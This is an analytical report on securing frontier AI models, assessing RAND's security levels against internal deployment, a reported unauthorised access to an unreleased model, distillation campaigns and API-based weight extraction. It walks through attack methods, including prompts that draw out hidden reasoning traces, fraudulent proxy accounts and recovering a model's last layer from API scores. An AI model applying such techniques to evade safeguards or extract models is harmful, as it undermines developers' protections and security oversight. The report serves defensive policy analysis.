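Compartments make it harder to steal everything, but they do less to prevent smaller losses. Suppose a developer has four compartments, and a foreign intelligence service has an independent 30 per cent chance of recruiting someone in each. The service has a less than 1 per cent chance of getting into all four, but a 76 per cent chance of getting into at least one. If it gets into only one, whether the developer has thwarted the attack depends on what that compartment holds. Participants in the RAND workshop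 pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

This is a particular problem for ISL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. Its measures limit what each employee can see, but like the controls at Google, they don't cover what the employee remembers. It is hard to see how a developer could claim to have fully met ISL3's goal, even with every listed measure in place.

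### Why a developer might choose WSL4 and ISL2

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some developers to protect weights and insights to different levels. Their example is an organisation that aims for WSL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

A company whose latest model is good at hacking could sensibly choose WSL4 without ISL4. Anyone who stole the weights could use that ability straight away, so the company has good reason to guard them against foreign intelligence services. The main WSL4 measures apply to the servers that hold the weights and the people who work with them. ISL4 would affect nearly every researcher, restricting where they work, how they travel and what they publish. If competitors will discover the company's methods within weeks anyway, it might reasonably decide that protecting them doesn't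 justify those restrictions.

At ISL2, the company accepts that a criminal gang or a dishonest researcher could probably get its methods. WSL4 reduces that risk somewhat, because access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, and protecting the weights protects those techniques too. The company could also extend its insider threat programme to researchers who don't handle weights, which would take it part of the way to ISL3 at fairly low cost.

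RAND's scale is less suited to a company that publishes its weights but keeps its training methods secret. Each ISL benchmark includes the measures for the matching WSL by default, so ISL4 normally comes with WSL4. Such a company has no use for many of those measures. RAND leaves some room for these cases by asking only for an "appropriate" WSL, but it doesn't discuss what would be appropriate for a company that gives its weights away.

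### What secrecy costs and what it buys

Some people doubt that secrets this diffuse can be protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that completely isolating insights is extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible, but they argue that a developer can still reduce the risk substantially. That seems right for the lower levels. If a company stops posting recipes in open channels, a thief with one stolen password gets much less, even if the staff remember a great deal. The argument is weaker for the top levels, where the attacker can wait and needs only one person to talk. The Manhattan Project had spies despite wartime secrecy. Still, a leak that takes years to arrange may come too late to be much use in such a fast-moving field.

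A more serious objection is that secrecy slows research. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that compartmentalising research leaves fewer "eyeballs" on each problem. The experts at the RAND workshop mostly agreed that strong measures were needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense for a particular organisation. Participants from the intelligence world mostly considered physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or good value.

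Neither Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nor Dean estimate how much research a company would lose to compartments. If compartments slowed a developer's research by 10 per cent, it would lose a little over a month of progress each year. That loss would be worth accepting if the company would otherwise leak most of a six-month lead (about what Dean thought American companies had over Chinese ones), but not if its rivals would find the same ideas independently in a few weeks. Dean's scenario mostly avoids this trade-off, because AI is doing much of the research by the time OpenBrain isolates its staff.

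A stolen training recipe is also useful only to someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a thief without those resources could sell the recipe to someone who has them. They also note that some insights take few resources to use. Methods for refining a finished model, or for getting better answers from it, could let a small team improve a model that anyone can download. The objection is therefore strongest for methods of training large models from scratch.

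A capable buyer, however, can use a good method repeatedly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen the technique before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. Research on language models from 2012 to 2023 found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A state short of chips therefore has a strong motive to acquire methods.

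The paper cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite much lower reported training costs. DeepSeek put the cost of one final training run at $5.6 million, but this figure excluded earlier research, and outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Its success shows that methods can partly make up for fewer chips. It is weaker evidence about theft, because it doesn't show what a company could achieve with stolen methods and little hardware.

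Nobody outside the leading companies can easily judge what their current secrets are worth. RAND's appendix could draw its examples only from published research. Many of the field's most valuable ideas, including the transformer and learning from human feedback, spread because their inventors published them, and other companies then built on them. Keeping every new method secret would have prevented some thefts, but also held back much of that work.

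Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a developer should keep secret. They consider it a policy question whose answer may change as AI becomes more capable, and they expect each organisation to decide for itself. This is defensible in a technical report, but it makes an ISL much less informative than a WSL. Outsiders know which file a company means when it says it protects its weights at WSL4, but a claim to protect its insights at ISL4 might cover everything its researchers know or a single document. Dean's definition at least specifies which secrets count, although no company could rank them reliably. A developer that wanted outsiders to rely on its ISL would have to publish its rule for deciding what is secret, which it could do without revealing the secrets.

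## Unreleased models used inside the developer

AI developers usually run a new model inside the company for months before they sell access to it, and they never sell some models at all. Staff test the model during this time, and they also put it to work writing code or helping to build its successor. This practice, called internal deployment, has prompted three complaints about how the industry uses RAND's levels:

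- A developer's newest internal model may be worth more to a thief than anything it has released.
- An intruder who can send requests to a model can benefit from it without copying its weights.
- If a company's security duties begin only when it releases a model, the same model has weaker protection in the months before.

### Why a thief might prefer an unreleased model

*The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, makes the case for worrying about theft of unreleased models. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 but was holding back for months another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. A country that steals models only after their release will always be some months behind, so to catch up it has to steal the internal model. Theft also looks cheap compared with a training run that costs nearly $1 billion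 and needs chips that US export controls aim to keep from America's rivals.

According to AI Frontiers, companies will probably keep more of their best models to themselves as those models get better at AI research, because selling access would help competitors do that research too. Anyone who stole such a model would also gain a tool for building later ones.

An internal model's extra value to a thief depends on whether the company later releases it. Companies usually release a model by letting customers send it requests while keeping the weights secret, so a thief can still steal the same weights after release. Stealing them early gives the thief a head start of a few months. If the company never releases the model, the advantage could last much longer.

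RAND's 2024 report also covers internal models, so none of this counts against it. The report defines a frontier model by how it compares with the most advanced models at the time of its development, so a model can qualify before anyone outside the company knows about it. The essay uses RAND's security levels to argue that companies aren't protecting internal models well enough, and doesn't claim that RAND overlooked them.

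Internal models may still be harder to protect. Customers only need to send text and read the reply, but researchers working on an unfinished model often need to inspect or change its weights. At SL3, RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an output-limited server, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. RAND admits that many current research practices don't fit these rules, because popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives researchers full access to the weights. A company could therefore meet SL3 for the model it sells but not for the newer one its researchers are still changing.

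RAND's report assumes that a frontier model has to be available online nearly all the time, which makes it hard to isolate. An unreleased model has no customers, so its developer can more easily take it off the internet, if staff will put up with the inconvenience.

AI Frontiers supports its warning with two incidents at American companies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took algorithmic secrets about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, which gave outsiders a way to use them. Neither incident is known to have involved the theft of weights.

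### Using a model without copying it

A thief who copies a model's weights needs hardware to run them, but an intruder who gets into the developer's systems can use the model on the developer's hardware. With an employee's login, the intruder could ask an internal model to find flaws in widely used software and save the answers without taking the weights.

Some writers on AI safety argue that the internal use of unreleased models will eventually need protection as strong as that for weights. In their example, a developer whose AI has made its research ten times faster would want SL5 against the theft of its weights and, soon afterwards, equally strong protection against unauthorised use inside the company. Otherwise a foreign state might do its weapons research on the developer's computers. A state short of chips might even prefer this to stealing the weights.

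RAND's report is of limited help here because its scope is the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. At SL3, a developer must put "sensitive interactions" through a security review, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. But RAND doesn't count ordinary use of the model as a sensitive interaction, which makes sense for a model that millions of people already use but less sense for one the company has decided to keep from outsiders.

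Limits on outgoing data don't prevent unauthorised use. At SL4, RAND suggests capping the data leaving the protected servers each year at, for example, 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, so a thief would need 20 years to copy the weights. But the same cap would allow the model to output about 900,000 words of text an hour, far more than an intruder would need to get working attack code from it.

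The SL3 benchmark includes some measures that apply to how a model is used. The developer must monitor requests and block requests for dangerous content, attempts to get around the model's restrictions, and unusual numbers of requests. For sufficiently capable models, RAND also rules out any separate interface that avoids this monitoring. A company that followed this advice would not give its staff an unfiltered, unlogged version.

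Unauthorised use can reasonably be treated as less serious than theft, because a developer can cut off an intruder, and may be able to see from its logs what he asked for, but can't recall stolen weights. However, the intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced, and a list of unknown software flaws, for example, stays useful until somebody fixes them. The damage therefore depends on how much valuable work the model can do before anyone notices the intruder. A fortnight's access might yield little if the model answers questions, but would be very serious if it can do a year's research in that time. Protecting against unauthorised use as strongly as against theft seems excessive for the first kind of model but reasonable for the second.

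An intruder could also tamper with an internal model. AI Frontiers warns that a corrupted model could pass the fault on to later models it is used to train. It cites a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's outputs by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. RAND left tampering out of scope, but its SL3 benchmark includes regularly comparing the developer's security software with a trusted reference copy. RAND notes that a developer could extend this check to the rest of the system.

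RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that aims to protect algorithms and the data that passes through a model as well as its weights. The design divides the data centre into separate parts connected by links that carry data in only one direction. Because it requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be difficult to use for a model that researchers change every day.

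### The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most closely guarded models, without stealing it. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks, according to The Next Web. The company shared it with a small group of firms, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so it was not purely internal. The firms were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers obtained anything similar.

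Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. The report relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named. One member of the group worked for a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's findings. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

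Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that this information included Anthropic's naming formats for earlier models. The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, it told reporters that it had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, states that Anthropic reported revoking the access and had no other access control concerns. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, had written on 23 April that the group could still use the model,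 so the intrusion may have lasted more than two weeks.

The group's access is fairly well established, since Anthropic would otherwise have had nothing to revoke, but how the group got it is less certain. Nearly all the press accounts of the method are based on Bloomberg's report, and Anthropic's statements don't describe the method or name a control that failed. None of the accounts suggests that the group copied the weights.

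### Which control failed

If the reports are accurate, the most likely failure was in authorisation, the check on what a user may do once the system has confirmed who they are. The contractor's employee apparently had genuine access to the vendor's environment but guessed where Mythos was, which someone with permission to use it would not have needed to do. This suggests that the system recognised the employee but didn't check whether their permission covered Mythos. Shane Fry, an outside security executive who had not investigated the incident himself, gave a similar account in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*. He said the users had reportedly got in just by changing a model name.

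The employee also seems to have given other people access, perhaps by sharing an account. RAND's benchmarks include measures against both failures, most of them at the lowest security levels.

| Measure in RAND's benchmarks | First level | Likely effect in the Mythos case |
|---|---|---|
| Give each user the fewest permissions the job requires | SL1 | Could have blocked the contractor's employee from the model |
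| Ban the sharing of accounts and devices | SL1 | Could have kept the others out, if the company enforced it |
| Review the security of every vendor | SL2 | Might have exposed the weakness beforehand |
| Require vendors who can reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer | SL3 | Might have closed the vendor's environment as a way in |
| Monitor and block suspicious requests | SL3 | Probably little, because the group asked for harmless things |
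| Cap the data leaving the servers that hold the weights | SL4 | None, because the group needed only ordinary answers |

As with Ding's theft from Google, measures designed specifically for weights would have done little compared with ordinary security measures. A developer could meet the goal of SL4 for its weights and still have this gap at a vendor. To close it, the developer would have to treat permission to use an unreleased model as sensitive in its own right. RAND's SL3 rule on vendors allows this because it covers sensitive material in general, but the developer has to decide what counts as sensitive.

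The case is weak evidence of how a determined attacker would fare. These users apparently wanted to try the model and avoid attention. An intelligence service with the same access might have asked for ways into a bank's network, and Anthropic's monitoring might have caught it. But a patient attacker could hide harmful requests among ordinary ones. Checking who makes each request would help against both, whatever they ask for.

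### When security duties begin

RAND's levels do not specify when a company must start protecting a model. RAND suggests that a developer could match its security measures to each model's assessed risk, or apply them by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. The default approach would cover a model from its first day of internal use. If a company waits until release to protect a model, the fault is in the company's policy rather than in RAND's levels.

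Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally until May, and puts its SL3 measures in place only at release. A thief who copied the weights in February would already have the file those measures are meant to protect, and the developer could not get the stolen copy back.

A company could instead apply its security measures once testing finds a dangerous ability in the model. This is better, but the model remains exposed until testing finishes, and the company may then need months to put the measures in place. RAND advises organisations that have to climb several levels quickly to start early on the measures that take longest. In practice, a developer therefore has to begin securing a model before training it.

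Protecting every experiment as if it were dangerous would slow research for little benefit, since many test models are weaker than ones already on sale. A reasonable compromise would be to assume that a major new model is at least as capable as its predecessor until tests show otherwise. The developer would apply the predecessor's protections from the start of training and strengthen them if tests showed that the new model was more dangerous.

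Whether the complaint about timing applies to a company depends on the wording of its framework, which the company can change at short notice. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for narrowing the security requirements of ASL-3, a safety level in its Responsible Scaling Policy, about a week before it announced that it had put them into effect. After the change, ASL-3 no longer required protection against theft of the weights by employees who had any access to "systems that process model weights".

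Anthropic revised its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer required protection against the theft of model weights by employees with access to systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was less sure, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had that access. The exemption matters especially for unreleased models, since many of the people who build and test them probably work with those systems. RAND's SL3 doesn't exempt these insiders, so a company could have met the revised ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

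Outsiders can't easily check any of this before a release, because they may not know the model exists. AI Frontiers proposes that the US government require leading developers to disclose more about their most capable internal models, including how they use and secure them. It also recommends that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests some models that developers voluntarily submit before release, start testing models earlier in their development. If the disclosures were public, thieves would learn which unreleased models to look for. Reporting confidentially to the government would largely avoid this risk, provided the government could keep the reports secret.

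## Distillation campaigns against commercial models

Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market, so the outsiders who got into it needed a gap in a vendor's controls. Once a developer sells access to a model, a competitor can become a customer and distil it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such distillation in 2026. Their complaints did not involve stolen weights, so a developer might reach a high security level and still lose much of what makes its model valuable.

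### How a competitor copies a model through its API

The copier starts with its own model, called the student, which may be one another company has published for anyone to download. The copier picks a skill, such as programming, writes thousands of tasks that require it, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It then filters out the bad replies, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and trains the student on the rest.

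In this training, the student predicts the teacher's reply one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token based on the task and the reply so far. The training software then adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of the token the teacher produced. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigned to it, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10 per cent and about 0.1 for 90 per cent. After millions of tokens, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

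A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. An API usually returns only the text, sometimes with a few of the probabilities, so an outsider gets less information from each reply and has to send more queries.

The copier can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's attempts at a task. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

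Distillation doesn't reveal the teacher's weights, architecture or training methods. The student learns only the behaviour that the copier's questions elicit, so thousands of programming tasks would teach it little about medicine. It also doesn't automatically inherit the teacher's safeguards. The copier can delete every refusal from the training data, and Anthropic warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep those protections.

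### Why copiers want the reasoning

Many recent models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. These traces are especially useful to anyone trying to copy the model. The answer to a competition mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model almost nothing about how to solve the next problem. The trace may run to thousands of tokens and show how the teacher model chose a method and corrected its mistakes.

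Developers therefore often hide the trace or show customers only a summary, and copiers try to get around this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's main AI model. The prompts told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the user's own language, apparently to make it output its full reasoning. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces.

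Anthropic says DeepSeek used a different method on Claude, asking it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may not match how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can learn from it as long as the steps are sound.

### How much ability a student gains

The best public measurements come from researchers who distilled models openly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek also trained one of the same base models by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples. The scores are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

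| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion weights) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled student (32 billion) | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same base model, reinforcement learning only (32 billion) | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled student (1.5 billion) | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The larger student model came within 10 percentage points of a teacher about twenty times its size, and did far better by learning from the teacher than by practising on its own. The smallest student scored far below the teacher, so anyone copying a model this way still needs a capable model to start from.

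A copier may not need many examples, either. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. After training, the student model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8, while the Gemini model solved 18. The student model had probably learned most of the mathematics already, and the examples trained it to apply what it had learned.

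Both experiments used full reasoning traces, so a copier who sees only summaries would probably gain less from distillation. They also mainly tested subjects with easily checked answers, so they provide little evidence of how well distillation transfers judgement in long, open-ended work. Distillation may transfer the results of reinforcement learning more readily than the broad knowledge a model absorbs from its original training text. If so, copiers will gain more as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

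### OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Later that month, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. DeepSeek's researchers responded in exchanges with the referees of their paper, which Nature published that September. They said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages that might contain AI-written text.

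DeepSeek's denial is narrower than the accusation. OpenAI hid its reasoning model's full reasoning at the time, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it, but DeepSeek could still have trained on ordinary answers. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much of any such text came from the open web and how much from deliberate requests to OpenAI.

OpenAI repeated the charge a year later. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new methods of getting past its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). In testimony to the House that April, the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 with a distillation attack, though the public evidence doesn't support that much confidence.

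### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

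In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese companies in its next account of the problem, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for four of them.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
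| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure given |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

According to Infobae, Alibaba made Claude set out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Alibaba allegedly used the results to train three versions of Qwen, its family of models. At its peak, the campaign sent almost 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

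Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent their own customers' requests to Claude, which is harder to spot. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 requests and showed its customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. This gave Moonshot real user questions, with answers to train on. Forwarding requests also exposed customers' secrets. Хакер's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that one request sent through DeepSeek contained working login details for a Russian government database.

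SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought saved conversations with Claude from third parties, according to Хакер. Buyers of this data don't need an account with Anthropic. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers such purchases much harder to stop than direct attacks.

The table does not measure how fast distillation grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to what a company gained, since 1,000 well-chosen examples may help a student model much more than a million routine ones.

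Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It matched some of Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret it, because the company supports US chip export controls and argues that distillation makes Chinese developers look less dependent on American technology than they are. Even so, Anthropic's account is specific enough that large-scale unauthorised use of Claude is quite likely. The account is much weaker evidence of how good the Chinese models would have been without that use.

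### What governments have said and done

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to ASIS International, he warned that they could release products that appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

On 8 September three US security agencies went further in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The advisory recommends that American developers do three things:

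- look for unusual prompts, accounts and patterns of use
- subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers
- share information with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers

Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek had released both R1 and V3 by January 2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but both American models came out after the period the advisory gives. The advisory also says Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

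The agencies infer that distillation is the core of these companies' development partly from the scale of the campaigns, but scale alone can't show this, because a company might send 100 million requests and still owe most of its progress to its own research. Settling the question would require comparing models trained with and without the copied data.

China called the allegations "unfounded accusations" and described distillation as a common industry technique, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Martindale reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI companies. Distillation is common practice, as American developers also say, but that doesn't address the claims about fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

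Google describes distillation as intellectual property theft. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called this a "somewhat loaded position". AI companies, including Google, trained their own models on vast amounts of text without the writers' permission. This weakens their moral complaint, but it doesn't affect whether distillation makes a developer lose its lead.

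### What RAND's measures were meant to stop

RAND already mentioned learning from explanation traces as a newer form of distillation. Some of the protections it suggests fit the campaigns of 2026 much better than others.

RAND justifies its SL3 cap on queries from one set of credentials on the grounds that extracting all the weights would probably take an attacker months, even at 100 tokens a second. Distillation can take much less time. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, one account at that speed could complete 8,640 exchanges a day. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would take it a little over 17 days.

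The larger campaigns also spread their requests over many accounts. On Alibaba's busiest day, each of its 3,500 accounts would have handled about 860 exchanges. An account could have averaged 10,000 tokens per exchange and still stayed within RAND's example limit for the day. Moonshot reportedly used 5,380 accounts to forward its 300,000 requests, which comes to fewer than six per account per day.

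Another SL3 measure fits the problem much better. RAND asks developers to look for requests that appear to be part of a distillation attempt, block them, and suspend the account in severe cases. It also asks them to add up unusual activity across each user's sessions and across all users, to catch attacks that use many fictitious customers. Anthropic describes similar defences, and in February it said it had detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

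This kind of monitoring works best when the copier's requests look alike. Anthropic's February account describes repetitive prompts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, as a telltale sign. Requests forwarded from real customers don't have that pattern, and Anthropic identified them only after Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent millions.

SL4 adds what RAND calls output reconstruction, which makes small random changes to the model's outputs while affecting honest customers as little as possible. RAND's examples are adding noise to the token probabilities and passing outputs through a second model. Noisy probabilities make it harder to calculate parts of the weights and make distillation from probabilities less effective. They do little to protect a written solution, because a solution that is still good enough for a paying customer is usually good enough to train on.

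### How a developer could meet SL4 for storage and still lose out

Suppose a developer sells access to a model and follows RAND's SL4 advice on storing it. The weights stay on isolated servers, the hardware between them and the outside world accepts only simple requests to run the model, and confidential computing ensures that nothing leaves except the model's replies. An intelligence service tries for a year to copy the weights and fails. Meanwhile, a competitor buys access through a reseller and collects several million replies to train its own model. Every storage control has worked as intended, but none prevented the distillation, because it required only the replies that the controls let through.

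SL4's cap on outgoing data wouldn't prevent distillation. In RAND's example for a model of this size, the cap is 50 gigabytes a year. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, at about 4 kilobytes of text each, would use roughly 600 megabytes, just over 1 per cent of the cap. Alibaba's 151 million would need about 600 gigabytes, but a developer with that much business would have to run the model on many separate groups of servers, each with its own allowance. Replies to honest customers count towards the same total, so lowering the cap would cut off those customers too.

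RAND's low feasibility scores for distillation don't resolve the question either, because they measure only progress towards obtaining a model's weights. Alibaba may have made no such progress, even if Qwen improved a great deal.

The objection is fair when a developer promises only SL4 storage or implies that securing the weights secures the model. It is less fair to RAND, which foresaw distillation and proposed monitoring similar to what developers now do. A developer that adopted the whole SL4 benchmark would have this monitoring, but RAND's report wouldn't help it decide how much distillation is too much, because the levels don't measure capability lost without theft of the weights.

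### Why a distilled copy is a smaller loss than stolen weights

A distilled copy is usually weaker than its teacher, as DeepSeek's own experiments show. A distiller gets an imitation of selected abilities and has to pay for a capable student model and its training, while someone who steals the weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities no customer has thought to ask about. The distiller also depends on continued access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

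The difference between distillation and stealing weights matters most for dangerous abilities. A developer can refuse to help customers plan a cyberattack, which leaves a copier fewer examples to train on. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but found its defences too hard to get past and moved on to the older Opus 4.6. A thief with the weights could have run Fable without most of those defences, which is a good reason to reserve the strictest controls for weights.

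The inexactness of a distilled copy is less reassuring for a developer that mainly wants to protect its lead, because a rival doesn't need an exact copy to win customers with a cheaper product. The rival can also combine examples from several teacher models and then train further on its own, so the first teacher's ability doesn't strictly limit the new model's. The US advisory accuses MiniMax of using both Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model.

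### Who should stop it, and at what cost to customers

Many of the available defences are commercial or legal. A developer can check who its customers are, forbid distillation in its terms of service, refuse to deal with careless resellers and sue companies within a court's jurisdiction. These decisions involve sales teams, lawyers and governments as much as the security staff RAND was addressing, which partly justifies RAND's choice of scope. But terms of service do little to deter a company that hides behind a proxy in another country, and the developer still has to do the technical work of detecting coordinated accounts and protecting reasoning traces.

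Stricter limits would also burden honest customers. A cap low enough to stop the accounts that forwarded Moonshot's requests would allow only a few questions a day. Even Alibaba's 860 exchanges per account might not look unusual compared with the usage of a programmer whose AI agent works all day. Anthropic has instead tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often, so some students and small companies now face stricter checks before they can use Claude.

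Altering answers for suspected copiers, as the US agencies recommend, can harm honest customers in ways that are hard to see. If a developer had a million accounts, of which 3,500 belonged to copiers, a detector that caught 90 per cent of copiers but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 3,150 copiers and nearly 10,000 honest customers. Those customers would get slightly worse answers without knowing why. Google also uses defences that can degrade a student model's performance, but it hasn't said how often they affect ordinary users. Customers whose accounts are suspended at least know that something is wrong and have a chance to appeal.

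A developer could measure its exposure directly by paying an outside team to distil its model through the public API. The team would use disguised accounts and report how much its student model had improved by the time the developer noticed. At SL3, RAND already recommends hiring outside experts to attack a developer's systems, with special attention to the weights. Extending those tests to distillation would show whether the defences work, and repeating them with different limits on customers would show how much protection each restriction adds.

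## Information that leaks while a model runs

A competitor who distils a model learns from its answers. The answers, and the way they travel over the network, can also carry information that the developer never meant to send. This inference-time leakage takes three quite different forms:

- A customer works out part of the model's weights from the numbers an API returns.
- Someone watching encrypted traffic works out what a user is discussing with a model.
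- An intruder in the data centre hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers.

### Copying a model's last layer through its API

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied the secret last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20.

A language model's last step multiplies a list of numbers, the hidden state, by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In LLaMA 65B, whose weights researchers can inspect, the hidden state has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Every list of 32,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same 8,192 fixed lists. Once an outsider has collected enough score lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives the length of the hidden state, which engineers call the model's width. The same calculation gives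 the table of weights multiplied by an unknown square matrix, which reveals the table's structure but not its exact values.

No commercial API returned all the scores, but OpenAI and Google let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the full list of scores.

| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the layer |
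|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct. To protect the weights, the researchers did not copy the layer from the last three models.

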